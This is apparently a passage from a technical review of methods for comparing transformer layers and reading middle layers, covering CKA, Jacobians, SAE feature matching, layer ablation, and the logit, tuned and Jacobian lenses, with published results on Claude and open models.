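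A single outlier can make CKA misleadingly low or high. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes a demonstration in which moving one data point in one of two identical representations lowered their CKA to almost zero without making the classes any harder to separate. Massive activations probably raise CKA, because they keep a stable length and direction through the middle layers, as *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* reports. Suppose the representations X and Y from two layers each contain 1,000 ordinary rows of length 1 and one massive-activation row of length 100, which points the same way within each layer's own space. The long row contributes about 10⁸ to each sum of squares and the other rows contribute very little, so CKA is above 0.99 even if the ordinary tokens are unrelated across the two layers. It makes sense to leave out the first token here too.

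Even a well-measured CKA score is weak evidence about whether two layers do the same job. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026), which uses similarity between layers to decide which ones to merge, goes too far in describing CKA as capturing functional equivalence. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compared a version of CKA with stitching, which involves training a small map from a layer of one network into a layer of another and checking whether the combined network still works. The two methods could give considerably different results on two image datasets. The survey also reports a benchmark that checked more than 20 similarity measures against differences in model behaviour and found that none was consistently the best. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) interprets high CKA more carefully, as evidence that two layers preserve similar geometry but not that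 one is a copy of the other.

### Cosine, rotations and linear maps

Other scores differ from CKA mainly in what they allow to change between layers.

| Score | Change it ignores | What a perfect score means | Main way it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine | length | each hidden state points the same way at both layers | a large copied part hides small changes |
| Best rotation | rotation, and overall size after normalising | the two sets of hidden states have the same shape | directions may differ completely |
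| CKA | rotation, overall size | the same, judged from pairs of inputs | high with few inputs or one long row |
| Best linear map | any invertible linear change | the second layer is a linear function of the first | perfect fit with too few inputs |

Raw cosine compares h(l) and h(l+1) for the same token, without any fitting. If a layer adds something at right angles to h, with r times its length, the cosine is 1/√(1 + r²), so an addition 30% as long as h still leaves a cosine of 0.96. A high cosine means that the direction of the hidden state as a whole changed little, but a small part of it can still change a lot. For example, if the toy "plural" component in a hidden state of length 50 turns from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and the rest stays the same, the cosine between the old and new hidden states is 0.9996.

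Averaging hidden states over tokens before comparing layers makes the cosine harder to interpret. Pandey and colleagues averaged hidden states over prompts of 5 to 15 tokens, then based their three phases on the raw cosines between neighbouring layers. A massive activation on the first token would keep those cosines near 1 through the middle layers, no matter how the hidden states of the other tokens changed.

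Orthogonal Procrustes finds the best rotation from X to Y by minimising ‖XQ − Y‖² over orthogonal matrices Q. The solution is Q = UVᵀ, where XᵀY = UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition. Unlike CKA, this method gives an explicit Q to inspect. If Q is close to the identity, the directions with enough variance to affect the fit have mostly stayed the same.

A linear map can also stretch some directions and shrink others, so it always fits at least as well as a rotation. But when there are no more inputs than coordinates, it can usually fit any Y perfectly, even random numbers. Kornblith and colleagues prove a more general result: any score that is unaffected by invertible linear changes is the same for every full-rank representation with at least as many coordinates as inputs. A model with 4,096 coordinates therefore requires many thousands of inputs, and the fit is only meaningful if it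 holds on inputs not used for fitting.

### Nearly linear layers

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, fitted linear maps between consecutive layers of decoders including GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM. They centred the hidden states, scaled X and Y to total size 1 and computed

linearity = 1 − min ‖XA − Y‖², over all matrices A

The scores were close to 1 in every model, and the main reported figure was 0.99. The abstract calls this a Procrustes similarity, but the minimum is over all linear maps, so a high score isn't evidence that consecutive layers differ only by a rotation.

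Most of the score comes from the skip connection, because the layers' own outputs were very short compared with the hidden states they were added to. Suppose a layer adds a vector that is r times as long as h and unpredictable from it. Copying h then leaves a fraction r²/(1 + r²) unexplained. For r = 0.1 this is 0.0099, so the linearity is 0.99 even though the layer's own output is not a linear function of h. When Razzhigaev and colleagues subtracted the previous hidden state and fitted only what each layer had added, the score fell significantly. They also found that in some layers of OPT-1.3B a few tokens had much larger errors than the rest, so an average can hide occasional strongly nonlinear steps.

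The linearity score of the full hidden states fell slowly during pretraining, but the score of what each layer adds rose during fine-tuning. It rose by between 0.004 and 0.382 in all 28 combinations of seven models and four tasks.

A higher raw cosine between two layers does not always come with a better linear fit. Razzhigaev and colleagues trained small Mistral-style models with a penalty that pushed neighbouring layers' hidden states to point the same way, and the linearity scores went down at every layer. They suggest that the models compensated with more nonlinear processing, but haven't tested this.

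The 0.99 figure is not a general property of transformers, since other fits between layers are much looser. *CAST* (2025) estimates a linear map between each pair of consecutive layers and studies its singular values. According to Fernando and Guitchounts, those maps explain only about 62% of the output of deeper layers when fitted to GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B.

The skip connection has to be subtracted when testing whether a layer's computation is linear, because the copied input would otherwise hide any nonlinearity. But a prediction of what happens to a vector added at layer 12 has to include the skip connection, because the model copies that vector forward. Even then, a fitted map that scores 0.99 on whole hidden states leaves 1% of the variance unexplained, and a concept that accounts for 0.5% of the variance could be entirely within that 1%. A map can therefore fit hidden states well and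 still convert a steering vector badly.

### Jacobians by depth

A linear map fitted to many hidden states describes how they differ between layers, while a Jacobian describes what happens to a small change in one hidden state. The exact Jacobians that Fernando and Guitchounts computed for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B show how much each layer rotates that change.

A singular value decomposition J = UΣVᵀ gives the input directions that a layer amplifies most (the first columns of V) and the output directions they map to (the first columns of U). Fernando and Guitchounts took the top 64 of each and measured the overlap between the two sets, which they call self-alignment. A symmetric matrix scores 1, because it stretches or shrinks along fixed directions without turning them. Two random sets of 64 directions in 4,096 dimensions score about 0.016. In Llama, the overlap rose from 0.04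 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29. The table gives averages for three depth ranges, split at layers 5 and 20 in the 32-layer models and at layers 8 and 28 in the 42-layer Gemma.

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.66 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| OLMo 3 7B, before training | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

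Fernando and Guitchounts describe the early layers as dominated by rotation and the late ones as nearly symmetric. The comparison with untrained OLMo suggests that the architecture accounts for the near-symmetry of late layers and that training makes the earlier layers rotate vectors more. With the skip connection removed, Llama's self-alignment stayed below about 0.20 at every depth. So late layers look symmetric because copying through the skip connection makes up more of the total, though their own computations still move changes into new directions.

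This agrees with what the shrinking size of J − I suggested about moving directions between late layers. It has the same limit, because the direction being moved may not be among the 64 most amplified.

They also found that about 98% of the eigenvalues came in complex pairs at every depth, which they interpret as a sign that transformers route information through rotations. This finding is weaker than it looks, because nearly 99% of the eigenvalues are complex in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of independent, normally distributed random numbers, which has only about 51 real eigenvalues on average. The change in self-alignment with depth is better evidence, since it differs from both chance and the untrained model.

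Fernando and Guitchounts also checked whether one layer's most amplified output directions are the input directions that the next layer amplifies most. In Llama, the overlap was 0.016, which is chance level, and 0.019 with the skip connection removed. Only trained OLMo showed some coordination, with overlaps of 0.09 to 0.15 in layers 6 to 14 when the skip connection was removed. By this measure, most layers do not depend especially strongly on what the previous layer added.

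Over many layers, the effects still accumulate. Changes made just before Llama's last layer reach the output with an effective dimension of about 436, compared with 6.7 for changes made at the bottom. Training produces much of this narrowing. In OLMo, the effective dimension across the whole stack fell from about 326 before training to about 42 after. When Fernando and Guitchounts kept each Jacobian's eigenvalues but removed the part that makes its eigenvectors non-orthogonal, Llama's effective dimension rose from 7.1 (the 6.7 above, calculated slightly differently) to 45.4.

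These Jacobians leave out the effect of context. Fernando and Guitchounts passed the last token's hidden state through each layer on its own, so attention had no other tokens to attend to. They took all their text from WikiText-2 and averaged Jacobians over 1,000 samples before computing self-alignment and eigenvalues. If a layer turns vectors differently on different prompts, the averaged Jacobian could differ from the Jacobians for individual prompts.

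### Matching SAE features

Researchers can use SAEs to compare individual directions across layers. Each column of an SAE's decoder is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstructed hidden state. If a feature at layer 12 and a feature at layer 13 have nearly parallel decoder columns, they may represent the same concept.

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, try to pair all the features at two layers one-to-one so that the total squared distance between paired decoder columns is as small as possible. Hidden states get longer with depth, so the same concept can have a larger coefficient at a later layer. To correct for this, they use SAEs in which each feature is active only above a learned threshold, which grows along with the hidden states. Multiplying each decoder column by its feature's threshold before matching improved the matches.

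Balagansky and colleagues tested the method of pairing features across layers on Gemma 2, using GPT-4o's descriptions of each feature. Another language model judged whether the descriptions of paired features meant the same thing. Almost none did in the first layers, but the number began to rise after layer 10. Paired features were also active together less often in early layers, though the rate did not fall to zero. Balagansky and colleagues report that features persist over several layers.

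The lack of matches in early layers doesn't prove that features change faster there. Balagansky and colleagues attribute it mainly to differences between the SAEs, which had very different numbers of active features at those depths. They also suggest that early features may mix several concepts, so one short description doesn't capture them. But according to the Jacobian results, early layers also turn directions more, and we can't distinguish these explanations by matching decoder columns.

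Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, trace features backwards. For each feature after a layer, they find the most similar decoder column in SAEs at three places: the hidden state before the layer, the attention output and the MLP output. The pattern of similarities suggests where the feature came from:

- If it is similar only to a feature in the earlier hidden state, the layer probably passed it on unchanged.
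- If it is similar to an earlier feature and also to one in the attention or MLP output, the layer probably processed it.
- If it is similar only to a feature in the attention or MLP output, the layer may have created it.
- If nothing is similar, the method gives no explanation.

The cut-off between high and low similarity differs by layer. It needs to be well above chance, because the method takes the best match from about 16,000 columns. For random vectors in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, the best of 16,000 matches has a cosine of about 0.08, while a single pair typically has 0.02.

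Laptev and colleagues found three ranges among the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B. Up to layer 5, the origin of many features was unclear. Layers 6 to 15 were fairly stable. From layer 16 on, more and more features came from the previous hidden state, and after layer 18 the MLPs introduced fewer new ones. This fits the Jacobian picture, in which copying dominates late layers.

They also tested whether matched features were causally connected by removing the earlier feature from the hidden state and checking whether the later one switched off. Removing the most similar earlier feature worked much better than removing one picked at random from the five most similar. When the earlier feature was in the MLP or attention output, the choice made little difference.

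To compare layers that are further apart, both groups chain together matches between neighbouring layers. Balagansky and colleagues expect chained matches to get worse with distance. For example, if 90% of the matches at each step are right and errors are independent, only about 35% of ten-step chains contain no error. Even a chain without errors doesn't show that the feature's direction stayed the same, so a feature can persist for ten layers without any one direction working in all of them. If the direction turns slightly at every layer, with a cosine of 0.95 between neighbours, and each turn is towards a new dimension, the cosine between the first and last directions after ten steps is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6.

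Training a single SAE on hidden states from all layers removes the need to match features between layers, because each feature has the same direction everywhere. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) found that many features in such an SAE were active at only one layer for a given token, and that the layer differed from token to token. They had expected features to switch on at some layer and stay on. In larger models, features were active at more layers. So the same direction can be useful for describing hidden states at many depths, even if it isn't active at all of them for any one token. The SAE may also split a concept whose direction changes with depth into several features, each covering a range of layers. Lawson and colleagues partly checked for this by first applying a fitted linear map at each layer, and the overall pattern stayed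 the same.

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced crosscoders, which allow a feature's direction to change between layers. A crosscoder is an SAE that reads several layers together and gives each feature one activation but a separate decoder column for each layer. The length of a column measures how strongly the feature is present at that layer, and the cosine between columns measures how much its direction changes. Lindsey and colleagues found that most features were strongest at a particular layer and faded on either side, often gradually enough to cover many layers. Because the layers share one activation, each feature is defined by the inputs on which it is active, so a crosscoder can represent one concept across twenty layers with a single feature even if the feature's direction in the last layer is at right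 angles to its direction in the first.

Similar decoder columns don't guarantee similar effects either. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests this with pairs of SAEs trained from different random starting points on the same layer of an image model. Of 512 strong matches at one layer, 208 failed a test of whether ablating one feature could substitute for ablating the other. None of 4,608 deliberately mismatched pairs passed, so a strong match is informative but far from sufficient. Matches between different layers involve changes in the model as well as differences between SAEs, so they would probably fail at least as often.

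The degree of feature overlap between two runs of a language model is also a poor guide to causal effect. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's direct answer with its answer after written reasoning, using the same SAE at the same layer for both. Ablating the shared features lowered the answer's probability far more than ablating random other features, but stronger overlap hardly predicted a larger drop. Above-median overlap raised the chance of an above-median effect by only 8% in relative terms.

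### Deleting, swapping and repeating layers

Another way to compare layers is to remove one, or run them in a different order, and see how the model's output changes. This does not require choosing a similarity score, and it shows whether a difference between layers affects the output.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad and colleagues (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones without retraining. The models kept 72 to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. Changes to the first and last layers did the most harm. Lad and colleagues propose that models work in four stages: they combine tokens into words and phrases, build up features, turn these into predictions and sharpen the predictions. Several kinds of evidence support this hypothesis, but tolerance to swaps would also be compatible with other divisions.

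Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, made larger changes, mainly to Llama 2 models. They skipped blocks of middle layers, ran them in reverse or random order, ran them in parallel and averaged the results, or replaced them with copies of the centre layer. Skipping or reordering layers reduced performance gradually, and more on arithmetic and reasoning than on other tasks. Replacing the middle layers with copies reduced performance more than skipping them. They conclude that the middle layers share a representation space but do different things in it.

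Part of this robustness follows from the skip connection. Let f₁ and f₂ be what two neighbouring layers add for the same input h, and let A₁ and A₂ describe how their outputs respond to a small change in the input. To first order, the result of running the two layers is

- in the normal order: h + f₁ + f₂ + A₂f₁
- in the swapped order: h + f₁ + f₂ + A₁f₂
- with the first layer deleted: h + f₂

Swapping the two layers keeps both main contributions and changes only the interaction between them, whereas deleting a layer loses its whole contribution. A swap will do little harm if each layer adds little compared with the length of h and doesn't depend much on what its neighbours have just added. Replacing layer 2 with a copy of layer 1 adds roughly f₁ twice and loses f₂, which may be why repetition did so much damage in the larger experiment.

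If a model still works well after two neighbouring layers are swapped, that is evidence that a layer can use hidden states from a slightly different depth. If the model changed most of its directions at every layer, a layer could use little of the input it received from the wrong depth, and the errors would be large. Reversing a block of middle layers is a stronger test than swapping two neighbours, because some layers then receive hidden states from a depth many layers away from the usual one.

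Good average performance after two layers are swapped is evidence about the hidden state as a whole, so a particular direction, such as a refusal direction, may still differ between the layers. Suppose layer 11 moves "plural" from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and layer 12 reads it from (0, 1). Swapping the two breaks that step, but the average loss hardly changes if most tokens don't depend on it. Later layers may also repair some of the damage. A model could also be robust to a swap because neither layer matters much for the test.

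The choice of test strongly affects how necessary a layer appears. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) looked for blocks of layers whose input and output point in nearly the same direction. They removed the block with the smallest angle between them and repaired the model with a little fine-tuning. In some models, they could remove up to about half the layers before accuracy on multiple-choice questions collapsed, but the loss on ordinary text rose steadily. The layers had looked unnecessary partly because the questions did not test what those layers contributed. Fine-tuning also affects the comparison, because a retrained model can adapt to an input that its layers could not originally use.

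Linear fits can also guide layer removal. Razzhigaev and colleagues deleted the layers with the highest linearity scores and found that they could remove a few with little harm to the model. Replacing those layers with fitted linear maps, then training the maps to imitate the original layers, raised the model's loss less than deletion alone. So the layers did more than copy their input, and linear maps could capture part of what they did. Kornblith and colleagues made an image network eight times deeper by repeating layers. CKA between the last layer and more than half the others was high, and classifiers trained on successive layers stopped improving less than halfway through the network. CKA did identify layers that added nothing in this case, but the network was an extreme example with no skip connections.

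Most of these deletion experiments used older models. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) studied newer ones, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3. Layers in the second half contributed much less, relative to the hidden states they add to, than layers in the first half. Skipping one of these later layers also had much less effect on the layers after it. The smaller relative contributions are consistent with Lombardo and colleagues' finding that additions get longer with depth, because the hidden states get longer too.

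Csordás and colleagues fitted linear maps from the layers of a shallower model to those of a deeper one, and the best fits were between layers at the same relative depth. They take this to mean that the deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers. This result supports matching layers across models by relative depth, whereas Lombardo and colleagues' phase boundaries support matching layers near the output by their distance from the final layer. Each method may be right for a different part of the model, because a few extra layers near the output make little difference to a fit across the whole depth.

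## Reading a middle layer through the output vocabulary

The last layer differs from the others because the unembedding turns its hidden states into a score for every token. If someone can convert a hidden state from layer 12 into the form it would have at the last layer, they can apply the unembedding and get a ranked list of words. People call such a conversion a lens. The three best-known lenses share one formula:

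lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(Mh + b))

Here h is the hidden state at layer l, W_U is the unembedding, and norm is the model's final normalisation. The lenses differ only in the matrix M and the constant vector b.

| Lens | M | b | Where the map comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | the identity | 0 | no fitting |
| Tuned lens | one trained matrix per layer | trained | training to match the model's final word probabilities |
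| Jacobian lens | J_l, an average Jacobian from layer l to the last layer | 0 | averaging over positions and prompts |

The logit lens, introduced in 2020, gives the prediction the model would make if every later layer added nothing. It works well near the output, where the skip connections carry the hidden state forward mostly unchanged, but badly in earlier layers, because later layers still change the directions used there.

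In the toy model, layer 11 moves "plural" from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Suppose layer 11 is the last layer and the unembedding row for a plural ending is (0, 1). The logit lens before layer 11 gives the ending a score of 0, although the model is one layer away from producing it. Applying the Jacobian of layer 11 before the unembedding gives a score of 1.

The tuned lens, from 2023, uses a trained correction for each layer. In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which computes the correction from the model's derivatives.

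### Building the average Jacobian

Gurnee and colleagues build J_l as follows:

1. Take one prompt and add a small vector δ to the hidden state at layer l and position t.
2. Attention carries the effect to later positions, so the final-layer hidden state changes at position t and at every later position t′. To first order, the change at t′ is K(t, t′)δ, where K(t, t′) = ∂h_final(t′)/∂h_l(t).
3. Average K(t, t′) over all pairs of positions in the prompt with t′ ≥ t.
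4. Average the result over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, sampled from text that resembles pretraining data.

In one line,

J_l = E[∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_l(t)], averaged over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t

A prompt of 128 tokens has 8,256 such pairs, but a single backward pass can cover all of them for one coordinate of the final hidden state. The coordinate is summed over all positions, and the backward pass gives the gradient of that sum with respect to the hidden state at every position and layer. Averaging the gradients at layer l over positions gives one row of J_l, so a model with 4,096 coordinates needs 4,096 backward passes per prompt. Because of the summing, the result is 64.5 times the average over pairs, but the final normalisation cancels any constant factor.

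Gurnee and colleagues stop at the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes made the word lists noisier. Results were fairly similar when they held the attention pattern fixed, used medians instead of means, or left out the first few tokens. Ten prompts were enough to outperform the other two lenses.

The lens also gives each token a direction at each layer. If u is a token's row in the unembedding, the token's score before the final rescaling is u·(J_l h), which equals (J_lᵀu)·h. The vector v = J_lᵀu is the token's lens vector at layer l. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) folds the learned scale of the final normalisation into u and shows that a small step along v raises the token's average score more than a step of the same length in any other direction. This follows because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. So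 v is a natural steering vector, though only for small steps and on average.

### Why average over contexts

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to produce a word with how it uses a concept in that prompt. In a question about how many legs an animal has, strengthening "spider" in a middle layer may raise the score of "eight". In a story, it may raise "web", and in many other texts it may raise "spider" itself at some later position. Averaging over prompts preserves the effect on "spider", because it recurs across contexts, and mostly removes the other effects.

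Averaging can greatly shrink an effect whose direction varies between prompts. Suppose one vector always shifts the final hidden state by 1 unit in the same direction, and another shifts it by 3 units in an unrelated direction on each prompt. Averaged over 1,000 prompts, the first shift still has length 1, but the second has shrunk to about 3/√1000, or 0.1.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, write the length of J_l v for a unit vector v as a product:

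‖J_l v‖ = a(v) × ρ_position(v) × ρ_context(v)

The factor a(v) is the average length of v's effect on final hidden states. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1. The position factor is high when v has the same effect at all later positions, as it might for a document's topic, and low when the effect keeps changing, as it might for parts of speech. The context factor is high when v has the same effect in different prompts. An instruction such as "today is opposite day" would lower it, because the model must then process the same content differently.

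This equation follows from the definitions of the factors, so it holds for any model, but it doesn't show that real models contain many directions that score high on all three. Ostrow and colleagues tested their predictions on an artificial task with a small transformer, and nobody has replicated the work.

They also point out that an average matrix need not resemble any of the matrices being averaged. In four open models, the largest singular values of the average Jacobian differed visibly from those of single-prompt Jacobians. The J-lens therefore describes what a vector tends to do across many texts, and may poorly predict what the vector will do in a particular one.

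### What the J-lens shows at each depth

Gurnee and colleagues developed the lens at Anthropic and applied it mainly to the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and numbered them from 0 to 100, so layer 38 is 38% of the way through the model.

They first used CKA to compare the full set of lens vectors between layers. The layers formed an early block covering roughly the first third, a long middle block and a short late one. Because CKA ignores rotation, two layers in the same block can still have different lens vectors for the same word. Sampling only 25 layers makes the borders look sharper than they are, and in some other models the change was more gradual.

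Other measurements put the middle block at about layers 38 to 92:

- In the first third, the word lists were mostly noise. The scores had a nearly bell-shaped distribution, with few words standing out, and the top word almost never matched the model's next token.
- In the middle block, a few words stood out clearly, and the same word often stayed at the top over several neighbouring positions. Many of these words appeared in neither the prompt nor the output.
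- In the last few layers, the top word changed from position to position again and usually matched the next token.

The intermediate results of an arithmetic problem can appear in order across the middle and late layers. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5, a larger model, the text "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". The number 21 reached the top of the list around layer 71, 42 followed about eight layers later, and the answer, 49, reached the top only in the final layers.

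The lens vectors also change direction with depth. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, a token's lens vector is nearly at right angles to its unembedding row. Their average cosine similarity then rises to about 0.7 within about 20 layers and approaches 1 at the end. So the direction that promotes a token early in the middle block is quite different from the one that promotes it at the output. The logit lens uses the output direction at every layer, which is wrong for the earlier ones.

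Both boundaries come later than in most accounts based on the shape of hidden states, though those accounts use different models and measurements. Lens statistics depend on the words a hidden state promotes, which account for little of its variance. Gurnee and colleagues approximated each hidden state as a sum of a few lens vectors with positive coefficients. In the middle block, about 25 vectors did better than chance, but together they explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions explained.

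A component that explains little of the variance can still be important. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction picked out by the averaged Jacobian can explain almost none of the variance or almost all of it, because the Jacobian measures the effects of changing a hidden state, not how much hidden states vary. Consistent with this, Guda finds that the prediction direction is nearly at right angles to the main directions of variance.

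### Swapping one word for another

To test whether the model uses what the lens shows, Gurnee and colleagues exchange two concepts in the hidden state and leave the rest alone. Let V be the matrix whose two columns are the lens vectors of "soccer" and "rugby". The pseudoinverse V⁺ gives the coordinates c = V⁺h, which say how much of each vector the hidden state contains. Exchanging the two entries of c gives c′, and the edited hidden state is

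h′ = h + V(c′ − c)

If the coordinates were 5 for "soccer" and 1 for "rugby", they are now 1 and 5. The part of the representation at right angles to both lens vectors stays the same. The pseudoinverse is necessary because lens vectors for related words overlap, so a plain dot product with one would also include a contribution from the other.

In the main test, Sonnet 4.5 had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the model's choice for another item from the category at every token position. When they used lens vectors for the swap, the new item was among the model's five most likely outputs in 88% of trials.

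That result is less surprising than it looks, because lens vectors are calculated from which changes raise a word's score. A second, more informative version used ordinary concept vectors that don't depend on the lens. To get each one, the researchers took the model's hidden state just before it answered "Tell me about {concept}" and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They split this vector into a lens component, built from 16 lens vectors, and the remainder. The lens component contained a median of only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance. The researchers then scaled all changes to the same size so that neither part had an advantage in strength.

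| What they swapped | New item among the top five outputs |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% |
| Lens component of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vectors | 5% |

The remainder's small effect also seems to pass through the lens vectors. When Gurnee and colleagues held the relevant lens coordinates at their original values in all layers, so that later layers could not write the concept back in, the 5% fell to zero.

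Lens vectors should be best at naming a word, so questions with an unstated middle step are a harder test. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model must first work out that the animal is a spider. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, these swaps produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

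Swapping the middle step worked at earlier layers than swapping the answers directly, by about 17% of the depth. This would be odd if the vector for "spider" worked by already containing some of "8", because both swaps would then change the same thing. In another 90 prompts, the lens component of a difference-in-means vector for the middle step changed the answer in 61% of cases, and the rest of the vector changed it in 28%. The 28% fell to 6% when the lens coordinates were held fixed. So the rest of the vector matters more here than in the naming test, mostly through its effect on later lens coordinates.

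The model uses the lens vectors for some tasks but not others. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages in different languages and replaced the lens vector for the language's name with that of another language, for example "Spanish" with "French". When asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language, the model then named a French author, but when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the word lists at similar rates in both tasks, so the same direction can be readable in two tasks even when the model uses it in only one.

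Swaps also fail for some concepts. When the researchers replaced one country, month, animal or number with another in prompts that called for 16 different facts, the answer matching the new concept ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the swap's strength. Countries worked best and number words worst. The best predictor of success was the cosine similarity between the original hidden state and the concept's lens vector, which makes it worth measuring before trying a swap. A low value can mean that the model isn't using the concept, or that it represents the concept along a direction that no single token matches. "Prompt injection", for instance, appears in the lists only as the separate words "prompt" and "injection".

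### The dispute over the tuned lens

Gurnee and colleagues say that the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output. On a prompt with the intermediate step "Mars" and the answer "red", the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increased. The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards. Gurnee and colleagues then built six sets of prompts with a known intermediate step that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output, and checked how high each lens ranked it. The J-lens did best on all six sets, and the tuned lens did worst overall. On two of the sets, where the next token was a full stop or a line break, the tuned lens recovered almost nothing.

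This comparison favours the J-lens by design, because the tuned lens is trained to predict the next token and the test counts only words that are not the next token. At predicting the next token, the tuned lens was the best of the three at every depth, and the J-lens was the worst through most of the network. The tuned lens is therefore still the better choice for finding when the answer becomes predictable, but not for finding steps on the way to the answer.

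The causal tests give stronger evidence for the J-lens. On the prompts with a middle step, ablating the J-lens vector for that step changed the model's output probabilities about twice as much as ablating the logit-lens or tuned-lens vector. Swaps along J-lens vectors also succeeded more often in all three Claude models.

Gurnee and colleagues also found that the tuned lens's matrix is close to the identity in the first third of the model. Nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens there comes from the constant b, which is the same for every input. A tuned lens can therefore predict better than the logit lens at an early layer without extracting anything more from the hidden state.

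In his part of *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, suggests a reason for the difference. A regression captures whatever usually accompanies a hidden state by the last layer, including associations that later layers have yet to compute. A Jacobian measures the effect of a change too small to set off that further processing.

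Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, argue that the two are closer than this suggests. Let f(h) be the average final hidden state at the current and later positions, as a function of the hidden state h at layer l. If h follows a normal distribution with covariance Σ, then integration by parts gives

E[Jacobian of f] = Cov(f(h), h) Σ⁻¹

The right-hand side is the slope of the linear regression of f(h) on h. So if hidden states are normally distributed, the average Jacobian would be the same matrix as the slope of a linear regression to the same target.

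The result depends on hidden states being normally distributed. For a single coordinate with f(h) = h³, the average slope and the regression slope are both 3 if h is standard normal. If h is always close to 1 or −1, the average slope is still about 3, but the regression slope is about 1. Ostrow and colleagues object that transformer hidden states are far from normal, partly because of massive activations. Yan and colleagues derived an error term for other distributions and found that it was largest in the early layers of Qwen3-8B. Their work is a preprint and has not been replicated.

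The experiments on Claude can't settle this, because the tuned lens targets only the next token, while the J-lens also covers effects on later tokens. According to Nanda, versions of the J-lens restricted to one position scored only slightly better than the logit lens in the quantitative tests, so the later positions may account for much of the gain. Fitting a regression to the same target as the J-lens would distinguish the two explanations.

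The effects on later positions are also uneven. In Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that a small fraction of position pairs accounts for most of the total squared size of the Jacobians. These are mainly pairs of the same or neighbouring positions, and pairs that include one of the few positions that influence many others or are influenced by many. Using only the top 10 to 20% of positions improved the lens considerably.

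### Are the early layers really silent?

Gurnee and colleagues raise this objection themselves. The J-lens produces almost nothing readable in the first third of the model, and they don't know whether this is due to the model or a flaw in the lens. Nearly all the measurements that mark the start of the middle block use the lens, so they can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

One experiment tested for a change across layers without using the J-lens. The researchers replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions, over 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. At each layer, they measured where the hidden state lay on the line between the two unmixed cases. In early layers, it moved smoothly as the proportions changed. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and jumped between them at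 a threshold. So the model's processing does change near the layer where the J-lens output becomes readable. But this doesn't mean that earlier layers had no readable content, since the J-lens showed the country a few layers in when the input was unmixed.

Other evidence suggests that the lens itself is responsible for the poor readings in early layers. Yan and colleagues derive two error terms, one for curvature and one for the distribution of hidden states. Both grow with distance from the output, and they offer this as the reason the lens fails early. The early lens vectors in Sonnet 4.5 also lie in a small subspace, which fits the narrowing that Fernando and Guitchounts measured in Llama 3.1 8B. If the narrowing is as strong in Sonnet 4.5, a lens based on early-layer Jacobians would rank the entire vocabulary using only a few numbers, whatever else the hidden state contained.

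An early layer can also contain a lot of information that doesn't tend to show up as output words. For example, Cheng and colleagues' classifiers could already identify syntax and meaning in the high-dimensional phase. An unreadable word list from an early layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer lacks a concept, and a probe is the better test.

### Results on open models

Claude's weights are not public, so outside checks use open models. Nanda, working with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia from an advance draft of the paper, fitted a J-lens to Qwen 3.6 27B with only 25 prompts. They left out the first four tokens of each prompt because their hidden states had very large norms. The CKA blocks appeared again but were less clean, with two or three overlapping bands in the middle where Sonnet 4.5 has one.

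The other results were mixed. Tests with foreign-language prompts and misspelled words worked, and swapping a word that the model was about to name had a weak effect in the right direction. Tests with poetry and arithmetic failed. Nanda thinks this may be because his team made errors or used a less capable model.

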